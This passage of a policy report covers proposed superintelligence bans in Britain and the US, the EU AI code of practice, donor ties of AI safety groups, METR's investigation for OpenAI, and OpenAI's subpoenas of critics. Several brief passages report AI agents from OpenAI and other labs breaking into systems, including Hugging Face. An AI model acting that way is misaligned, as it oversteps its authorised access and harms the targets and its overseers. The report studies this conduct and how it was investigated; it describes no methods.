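| Maximum penalty for a company | A fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines | Forced dissolution |

The British definition is hard to apply in advance because nobody can be sure a system could overpower the state until somebody has built it. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* therefore regulates the steps that might lead to such a system. It names four skills (hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology) and treats work designed to improve them materially as helping to develop superintelligence. A company could also commit an offence through recklessness, and a court would presume a substantial risk if the company's work had materially improved one of the skills.

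These rules would affect work companies do now. The draft would ban AI systems from doing a substantial part of AI research on their own initiative, and OpenAI says its agents already do some research tasks. A security firm that trained a model to break into clients' networks so that the clients could fix them might also be at risk, because the draft rules out the defence that the work was part of research for another purpose.

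The draft is also unusually strict about voluntary commitments. A company accused of deliberately developing superintelligence could not defend itself by showing that it had followed a code of practice or its own safety framework. California turned such frameworks into legal duties, whereas ControlAI would make them irrelevant to guilt. This makes sense if superintelligence is too dangerous to build, however carefully. The drafting still needs work. One clause sets the penalty for an offence under section 13(7), but that section only requires a minister to review an assessment, and the offence is in section 13(9).

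The American definition of superintelligence seems to have changed between the announcement and the bill's introduction on 23 September. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that merely "match" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. On a strict reading, some existing models might qualify. By the time the sponsors introduced the bill, they were describing a system that exceeds human performance across most domains.

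Sanders used AI companies' own safety statements to justify the bill. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, his office noted that major AI companies had said they would pause if their systems became too difficult to operate safely, but complained that none had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words". The office also cited the summer's break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some AI company employees endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher who said "we shouldn't be playing such games".

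ControlAI's founder, Miotti, wrote in September in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that his group had shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. The draft would ban superintelligence but let other AI development continue, an approach Miotti contrasted with "pacing" all AI. The American sponsors, Sanders and Casar, also wanted a pause on advanced AI, so they evidently didn't just adopt ControlAI's text. The pause probably made their bill harder for Republicans to support.

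### Did the sponsors hide ControlAI's part?

One objection to both bills is that the sponsors' publicity didn't say who had helped write them. This is a fair objection to the American bill, because *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the Orlando Advocate's copy of the sponsors' press release, credits no outside group.

The objection is much weaker in Britain. ControlAI wrote in *UK ASI Draft Bill*, a web page online by May 2026, that it had drafted the bill with a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, and that its supporters would soon introduce it. MLex named ControlAI as the drafter in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), the day before Sobel introduced the bill. Sobel had written publicly that he supported ControlAI's campaign, and he thanked the group in the Commons when he presented the bill.

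Outside groups also commonly draft bills, and California's official analysis of SB 53 named that bill's sponsors. A similar line in British and American bills would answer the objection with little effort. It wouldn't settle whether a proposed ban is a good idea, but readers have a reasonable interest in knowing who wrote it, partly because the author may have backers of its own, as ControlAI does in the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

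### What chance do the bills have?

Neither bill is likely to pass in its current form. Sobel introduced his under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but gives the bill little parliamentary time afterwards. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it in a letter that ControlAI published. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The second reading was due on 13 November, but a bill without government support rarely goes much further.

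Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were exploring narrower, targeted measures against national security risks. In October, the Plaid Cymru backbencher Ben Lake planned to use a Commons debate to call for limits on superintelligence and an international agreement, according to Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*.

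Both versions of the Sanders and Casar bill were still in committee after the midterms, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Unless Congress passes them before they lapse in January, the sponsors will have to start again. A Democratic majority might at least give them a hearing, but few Democrats have asked for anything this strict, and Trump opposes much milder rules.

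A national ban would also leave other countries free to build superintelligence, as Miotti acknowledges. Both bills therefore direct their governments to seek a global treaty. Des Browne (2026), a former defence secretary who advises ControlAI, argues that such a treaty is possible because no state has an interest in a technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty. He may be right about superintelligence, but governments do have an interest in the AI that comes just before it, and they may disagree about where to stop.

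### Who wrote the EU's code of practice?

The EU's AI Act sets out developers' duties in general terms. A code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how to meet them, and a company that follows it can more easily show that it complies. The code is voluntary, but its details influence what the regulator will expect.

Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may invite developers to "participate" in drawing up codes of practice, while civil society organisations "may support the process". Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and advocacy groups, joined the opening meeting for the general-purpose AI code in September 2024. Independent experts led four working groups and published three drafts, taking written comments on each, before the final version came out in July 2025.

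Developers also met the experts in separate workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access while other participants mostly depended on written comments and large online meetings. The Commission arranged the workshops because the developers knew their own systems and would have to follow the code. It also planned to share minutes with the other participants, but they would receive them after the discussion, too late to challenge a company's claim that a safeguard is impractical.

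The groups' biggest complaint about the text was its treatment of human rights. The early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks for developers to assess. The third draft, published in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Reporters Without Borders left the process that month, arguing that the draft neglected the threat to reliable information. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also objected that the drafters were narrowing the law.

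The final code only partly reversed this. It requires all signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks, including those to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide which ones matter. This suited AI safety groups better than rights groups. It doesn't show that the safety groups had more influence, because the companies' own frameworks already covered several of the same risks.

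The code also kept a requirement for outside testing. A developer of one of the most capable models must use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Most large Western developers signed the code, although xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused to sign.

The code is less helpful to watchdogs than California's law in what it requires companies to publish. Signatories send their full safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A group trying to repeat The Midas Project's comparison of OpenAI's promise with its conduct might find that the important sentences were only in the confidential version.

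### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, had protested that the guest list favoured large technology companies and left out the workers and communities most affected by AI.

The groups that attended the summit also criticised it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was one of three civil society representatives at the summit table. According to the institute, she praised the companies' promise to let governments test models before release, but warned that the summit risked entrenching "a handful of private actors". Most of the companies were slow to keep their promise on testing.

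Seven organisations and five individuals who attended also published a joint statement through the AI Now Institute. They wrote that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework" and that regulators and researchers should set the terms on which evaluators get access. They also wanted governments to enforce existing laws against harms such as discrimination instead of waiting for more research. The signatories admitted that they couldn't represent everyone affected because so few groups were invited, which made their statement more credible.

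Later summits included more groups but focused less on checking developers' promises. In Paris in February 2025, governments invited many more groups and discussed jobs, the environment and public-interest AI. Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration. Nobody was given the job of checking whether companies had published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, so that was left to The Midas Project.

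The latest summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, gave civil society the most opportunity to take part. It combined leaders' meetings with a huge public exhibition and hundreds of sessions, so groups that would never have got into the Bletchley summit could speak. Leading companies made new voluntary commitments to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. These commitments would help researchers, particularly in poorer countries, but they don't let outside groups check a company's claim that its model is safe.

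### Where can a group get a company's claim tested?

OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, which The Midas Project had no way to test, shows how much the three settings differ.

In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute has the expertise to test such a claim. However, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. OpenAI could refuse, and a campaign group has no right to ask the institute for a test.

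A parliamentary committee is the most accessible alternative. Groups can send it written evidence and suggest questions, and its members can question a company's executives in public. At hearings held by one House of Commons select committee, developers said they wouldn't release unsafe models. Other evidence showed that each company set its own safety thresholds and judged for itself whether it had met them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. MPs can't establish how autonomous a model is by questioning the people who made it. The committee wants a new regulator that could require independent verification and pause high-risk training. Groups could take disputed claims to this regulator if it had to consider their evidence.

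The EU already has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand a developer's documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If GPT-5.3-Codex fell under the rules for the most capable models, the Commission could obtain the test results that The Midas Project never saw.

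A group can't make the Commission use these powers. The Act's complaint procedure for general-purpose models is for "downstream providers", companies that build products on someone else's model. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model. Groups can send evidence to the Commission or the panel, or help a downstream company with its complaint, so a careful comparison of public documents might still lead to an investigation. They can also request the Commission's documents under the EU's transparency law, but the Commission may withhold the most useful parts to protect trade secrets. If the Commission ignored them, they could complain to the European Ombudsman, though the Ombudsman has no power over OpenAI.

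At a summit, the group could at best ask Sam Altman about autonomy in front of ministers, and would have no way to check his answer. Burnham wants to change this when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI under which independent experts could check that developers are managing their risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. Its value to outside groups will depend heavily on who chooses the experts and whether a company can refuse them. The Commons committee has opened a call for evidence on a global convention to accompany the G20 presidency, so groups can argue for a right of access before governments agree the text.

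## Who pays the groups, and how close are they to the companies?

A lawmaker who reads a METR report or takes a briefing from ControlAI relies on work that someone else paid for. Much of the money for AI safety groups comes from a few people who got rich in technology, some of whom have owned shares in AI companies. A few groups take money, services or access from the companies. These ties may affect which dangers a group studies and which companies it criticises, though they don't make the group wrong.

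### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is probably the largest funder of AI safety work. It mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its total for 2025 at over $1 billion, but that includes other causes, such as global health. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million that year, over twice its 2024 figure, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who backs ControlAI, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

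Rights and consumer groups mostly have other donors. In October 2025, ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and the Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on society. The Omidyar Network, set up by eBay's founder, has also funded the Tech Oversight Project. Public Citizen says it takes no money from companies or governments.

Individual gifts vary widely in size. The two Coefficient grants below appear in third-party copies of its grant records, Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* and *SeedAI — General Support*.

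| Recipient | Donor | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | About $665 million in cryptocurrency | 2021 |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $40 million in two gifts | February and July 2026 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank | Coefficient Giving | $11.5 million over two years | 2025 |
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a California campaign | OpenAI | $10 million pledged | 2026 |
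| SeedAI, a policy non-profit | Coefficient Giving | $1.6 million | March 2025 |
| METR | OpenAI | About $400,000 of free model use | July and August 2026 |

Much of the rest is hard to trace. Coefficient publishes a database of grants, but *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that it also makes grants it doesn't publish, and gives no total for those on AI safety. American non-profits file tax returns, but they can usually keep donors' names out of the public copy, and most returns covering 2026 won't appear until 2027. Super PACs must name their donors, but when a donor is a non-profit, the public record may show only the non-profit's name.

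Some donors have had a financial interest in the companies. Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. The cryptocurrency company FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic the next year, while a foundation run by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was paying for AI safety work. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then still purely a non-profit, $30 million in 2017 and got a seat on its board.

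This overlap may soon get much bigger. According to the technology site TNW, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, estimates from a model that AI wealth would produce about $40 billion a year in new giving if Anthropic and OpenAI go ahead with public share sales. If he is roughly right, many groups will depend on donors whose money came from the companies the groups are trying to restrain.

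### Anthropic's gift to Public First Action

On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the Public First network. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of American non-profit that can lobby without limit, do some election work and keep its donors private. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reported that the group has ties to two super PACs, one Democratic and one Republican.

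Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave the group another $20 million in July. On those figures, Anthropic had provided at most a quarter of the group's money by the end of June and at most 40% after its second gift.

When it made the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said that both donations were only for public education and policy work and couldn't be used to influence a candidate's election. The February announcement hadn't mentioned this restriction, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the first gift as money for candidates. A week later the group's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 on a New York congressional race, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed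 Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

The restriction matters less than it seems, because money is interchangeable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on policy advertising and half on elections. If a company then gives it $10 million for policy alone, the group can use that money for the policy advertising and spend the whole $20 million on elections, doubling its election budget without breaking the company's terms.

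Anthropic and Public First both favour transparency about frontier models, tighter export controls on AI chips, and no preemption of state laws unless Congress passes something stronger. Anthropic says these policies aren't for its own benefit, because they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. That argument works well for audits and for letting the government block dangerous models, a power Anthropic endorsed in July. It works less well for chip controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

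Anthropic's gift probably didn't change what Public First's leaders believe, since the company chose a group that already agreed with it. But it affected which beliefs lawmakers hear most often. A frontier company has no obvious reason to give $40 million to a group that wants it to stop training models.

A better test of Public First's independence would be an issue on which Anthropic had something to lose. One arose 12 days after the first gift, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A lawmaker who wanted to know whether the money had influenced Public First could start with what the group published about that decision.

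### OpenAI and Common Sense Media's ballot proposal

Common Sense Media and OpenAI opposed each other before becoming partners. In 2025, OpenAI's lobbyists fought a California bill on children's chatbots that Common Sense had co-sponsored, and Governor Newsom vetoed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure, which would not need the governor's signature.

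In December OpenAI proposed a rival measure that largely repeated existing law. Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) explains that under each proposal, the one with more "yes" votes would win. OpenAI's measure could therefore have defeated the stricter one even if a majority of voters approved both. Common Sense also had to consider the possible effect of an expensive campaign, since delivery and ride-hailing companies had spent $200 million to win a California ballot measure in 2020.

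On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint proposal, which Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, undergo independent safety audits, stop advertising to children and prevent chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with them. In return, Common Sense gave up its proposed bans on minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversation and on smartphones in schools. The joint proposal also dropped the original measure's right for families to sue and left enforcement to the attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

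Other advocates were unhappy with the terms and how Common Sense had reached them. John Bennett, who leads the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, complained that Common Sense had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out groups it had been working with, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. He also pointed out that changing the measure after voters passed it would require a two-thirds vote in the legislature. Common Sense's chief executive, Jim Steyer, had presented the deal as a way to get most of what he wanted. In March, EPIC (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the proposal.

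OpenAI also funded a campaign group, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, without making its role clear to the organisations it was recruiting. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* reported that several groups supported the coalition without knowing where the money came from. The leader of one non-profit told the San Francisco Standard that finding this out left "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

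The funding was technically public. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form the company signed for California's campaign finance regulator in January, gives the coalition's full name, which includes "sponsored by OpenAI". But a small charity reading an email about child safety is unlikely to search state campaign filings before replying.

The legislature, rather than voters, wrote the law that followed, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Newsom signed it on 10 September. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

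| | Joint proposal, January 2026 | SB 1119, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who negotiated | Common Sense and OpenAI | Three legislators, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon taking part |
| Harms covered | "Severe harms", which critics said left out emotional distress | Self-harm, sexual material, romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates users |
| Independent audits | Yes | Yes, with yearly risk assessments |
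| Changing it later | Two-thirds vote in the legislature | Ordinary legislation |

The law also limits children to two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* calls the law's audit requirement the first of its kind in the country. The critics were therefore right that California could get more than Common Sense had accepted in January.

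But the deal may have helped produce the stronger law. Once OpenAI had publicly endorsed audits and age checks, opposing a bill that contained both would have been awkward. The company also had other reasons to compromise, including lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, attributes OpenAI's support for the law to a broader decision to shape state laws instead of trying to stop them.

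### METR's terms at OpenAI

METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but it worked largely on OpenAI's terms. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes those terms in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

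| Question | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators had seven questions to answer |
| What was left out? | Earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned fixes |
| What could they see? | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning |
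| How long were they there? | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Who could edit? | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms |
| Who paid? | Not OpenAI, apart from about $400,000 of free access to its models |

OpenAI gave the investigators valuable access. They had expected to spend two days on site, but the company invited them back twice and gave them more data after they noted gaps in their early reports. They still had far more material than three people could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

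Most of the known deletions seem minor. The investigators quoted agents' reasoning more than 100 times in their private report. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report.

OpenAI's influence on the rest of the text is harder to assess. The investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to its comments. In a footnote, they say that METR relies on good relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They admit that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting and editing, but stand by their conclusions.

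OpenAI did not have to submit its own account to the same review. It published that account in a separate report the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work, but the investigators didn't see it in advance, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then "taking full credit for having an independent investigation". The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants more access for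 investigators, so that they can run the models involved, recreate the conditions and interview staff, which could take weeks or months.

For a lawmaker, the report's scope is a bigger limitation than its editing. The report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, including much that embarrassed OpenAI. But it contains almost nothing about whether OpenAI's planned fixes will work, which is what a lawmaker deciding on new rules most needs to know.

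### One network?

These ties have led to the broader accusation that a small group of connected people both defines the danger of AI and proposes the remedy. *The $43 Billion Machine*, from the conservative Bull Moose Project, makes this accusation most aggressively. It claims that Moskovitz and other rich donors have spent $5.9 billion and committed another $37.8 billion through "front groups" and "captive think tanks", and that 99.8% of their political donations have gone to Democrats.

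The headline figure is misleading because almost 87% of it is money that donors have promised but not paid. Much of the rest went to other causes, since Coefficient also funds malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. The donors named in the report don't obviously work together. They include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who joined Anthropic's board in 2025.

A more careful version of the accusation is harder to answer, because the same few donors fund technical research on dangerous AI, think tanks that design rules, and some of the people who advise legislators. *Politico* reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which had large grants from Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Donors also fund journalism. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI had complained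 about an NBC story on OpenAI's legal threats to non-profits. The reporter's fellowship came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which gets some of its money from a group in the story.

People move between these organisations too. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy before she joined METR. TNW reports that one of the two organisations OpenAI brought in after the attack had received a Coefficient grant. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Both founders of Public First, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, are former members of Congress.

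The groups and their donors can share a view without any conspiracy, because people who already believe AI is dangerous choose to work on it, and donors who share that belief pay them. But a legislator who hears the same warning from a researcher, a think tank and a congressional fellow may think she has three independent opinions when all three sources learned the subject from the same people.

Defenders of the groups reply that most of this is public. That is largely true of Coefficient's grants but less true of 501(c)(4)s, and legislators rarely have time to trace the connections. The defenders also point out that the other side has its own interests. The industry-backed Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026, and companies also hire well-connected people. Ann O'Leary, who negotiated SB 1119 for OpenAI, used to be Newsom's chief of staff. This is a good reason to be equally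 suspicious of both sides, but it doesn't rebut the accusation.

The network also looks less coordinated from the inside, since a coordinated effort to control policy in Washington would probably have kept funding its lobbyists. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strict rules on frontier models, closed in 2025 when it ran short of money. It had made mistakes, but large safety donors also tended to prefer research to lobbying.

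### Criticising a donor's company

Several groups have been tough on companies in which their donors have a stake, which suggests that the donors don't control them. ControlAI wants to ban the technology that Anthropic is trying to build, although Tallinn has backed both organisations. The Center for AI Safety, which has received large grants from Coefficient, has a political arm that sponsored SB 1047. An early version of that bill was too strict for Anthropic to support.

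Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and in 2026 its index gave his company xAI a failing grade. That is weak evidence of independence, because the institute has received far larger gifts since. Tallinn also co-founded the institute, and Anthropic came first in its index. But SaferAI ranked Anthropic first too, and the institute used the index to tell Anthropic to restore its promise to pause. The grades may be fair, but this evidence can't rule out some favouritism.

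The clearest evidence of restraint comes from the groups that work most closely with companies. METR admits that its need for access affected how it wrote about OpenAI. To get OpenAI's support, Common Sense accepted weaker rules than it had first proposed. It would call that a compromise, which any group that negotiates has to make.

On this small sample, critics who accuse safety groups of being a network are right that the groups share donors, assumptions and staff, but wrong that this protects the donors' companies from criticism. The groups are probably influenced more by a shared belief that catastrophe is likely than by anyone's shareholdings. That belief would lead them to overstate the danger, while depending on a company for access would lead them to understate its faults. A legislator therefore has to correct for the two biases in opposite directions.

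### How a lawmaker can allow for bias

The easiest remedy is for groups to disclose their financial ties in the letter or testimony itself. Nongovernmental witnesses before House committees already have to disclose relevant federal grants and payments from foreign governments. Committees could also ask for a group's five largest private donors, any money or free services from AI companies, and any shares in those companies that its leaders or main donors are known to own. If a donor has a good reason for privacy, such as fear of harassment, the group could withhold the name but give the amount and say whether the donor has a stake in AI.

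When 20 organisations sign a letter, an aide could also ask how many share a main donor, and give those signatures less weight as independent opinions about the danger.

Refusing company money helps, but METR refused payment and still had to keep OpenAI's goodwill. Evaluators would be more independent if they had a legal right of access and guaranteed funding from a levy on all large developers, paid through a public body. Until then, they could at least decline free services worth more than a small amount, or disclose them as METR did.

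Publication rights would address the problem METR described. Before starting work, an evaluator could get a contract that lets the company remove only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker from the report, with an outside arbiter for disputes. The company could correct facts but not ask for changes in tone. The evaluator could also give a regulator the uncut version and publish a list of the questions it wasn't allowed to investigate. Companies might invite fewer evaluators under such contracts, so this will probably work only if the law makes the investigation compulsory.

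## How do companies and their allies respond to critical groups?

In August 2025, OpenAI began using a lawsuit to find out who funds its critics. It subpoenaed non-profits that were campaigning over its plan to restructure. The same month, some of the industry's investors and executives set up an election fund, which later targeted a politician who had written one of the laws these groups wanted. OpenAI has also used several gentler approaches with the same critics.

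### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) benefits everyone. It later added a for-profit arm, which the non-profit's board controlled. In December 2024 it proposed turning that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under this plan, the non-profit would have kept a stake but lost control of the company.

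Critics objected that the non-profit might get too little for what it was giving up. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity, says the non-profit's assets "are owned by the public". Critics also doubted that the new company would keep to the mission. In a discussion published by Lawfare, one speaker pointed out that only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, and they have little reason to sue a company for favouring them.

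Encode took its argument to court in a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets an outsider offer the judge an argument without joining the case. It filed the brief in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, xAI, had brought to stop OpenAI's restructuring. In March 2025 the judge refused to block the restructuring but offered an early trial (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025).

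Other groups appealed to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. These officials supervise charities' assets, so they could hold up the deal, which no advocacy group could do. Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) backed an open letter, "Not For Private Gain", that urged the attorneys general to step in. The San Francisco Foundation asked California's attorney general to put the non-profit's assets under independent governance.

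In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. But OpenAI hadn't settled how much of the new company the non-profit would own or how the company would be run, so the campaign continued.

In June, The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project released "The OpenAI Files", a 50-page report on OpenAI's growth from a little-known non-profit into a commercial giant. It drew partly on confidential conversations with former employees. The Midas Project also organised an open letter asking OpenAI to explain its restructuring, which more than 10,000 people signed, according to Field.

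On 28 October 2025, both attorneys general allowed the restructuring, with conditions. The non-profit can appoint and remove the new company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The non-profit's safety committee can stop a model's release, and OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

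These terms gave the critics much of what they wanted on control. They also partly address the point about shareholders, because two public officials now have commitments they can try to enforce. Their weakness is that the two boards had almost the same members at the time, and directors are unlikely to remove themselves.

### What OpenAI demanded

A company in a civil case can subpoena people and groups that aren't parties to the case. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served the first known subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in early August 2025. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena while he was having dinner with his wife. On 19 August, a process server went to the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder and only employee, with one subpoena for him and another for his group.

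Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, received one that month, and his institute received another on 2 October. Field also names the San Francisco Foundation, LASST, the campaign group Ekō and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* that NBC News also counted at least seven non-profits.

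OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the nine requests to Encode, and thezvi transcribed them in *OpenAI #15*. Five were about links to Musk, and some of these also covered Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, or the Future of Life Institute. A sixth was about bids for OpenAI, including the one Musk made in February.

The other three requests didn't depend on any link to Musk. OpenAI asked for the name of every donor to Encode, with amounts and dates, and every document Encode had about OpenAI's governance and structure. It also asked for "all Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". The California legislature was still debating the bill at the time, and Encode was one of its sponsors.

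In its subpoena to The Midas Project, OpenAI asked for all of the group's funding sources and everything it had on OpenAI's restructuring, but didn't mention SB 53. OpenAI reportedly wanted documents from LASST about SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed, and AB 501, which might have barred the restructuring.

The groups seem to have given OpenAI very little. Encode replied that it had no funding from Musk and would not hand over any documents, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Calvin says OpenAI never answered. Kwon similarly says that Encode's lawyer told OpenAI some of the material didn't exist and refused to provide the rest, and that the deadline for gathering evidence then passed. Johnston also avoided producing everything OpenAI had asked for.

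No public ruling is known on whether OpenAI was entitled to this material. On 29 August, Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that a magistrate judge had blocked, at least for the time being, further demands for evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer and any part Meta had played in it. The judge had earlier allowed some of these demands but was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting. That remark supports the groups' complaint about breadth, but it isn't a ruling on their subpoenas. OpenAI has since won the case at trial (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits*, 2026), so the question will probably stay open.

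Even an unanswered subpoena costs money. Encode, which had three full-time employees, found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. Johnston then tried to buy insurance against legal costs, and he says every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He is the only source for this, but his account is plausible, because an insurer could refuse coverage if it thought another subpoena might follow, whether or not it considered the first one justified.

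The demands may also have deterred sources. If The Midas Project had complied in full, OpenAI would have learned which of its former employees had spoken to the group in confidence. Employees who know that a company can ask for such records have a reason to keep quiet, whether or not the group hands the records over.

### Why did OpenAI do it?

The sides disagree about why OpenAI sent the requests, and each has inferred the motive from the same few facts. Nobody disputes the requests' wording or that OpenAI sent them.

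| Explanation | Who offers it | What supports it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
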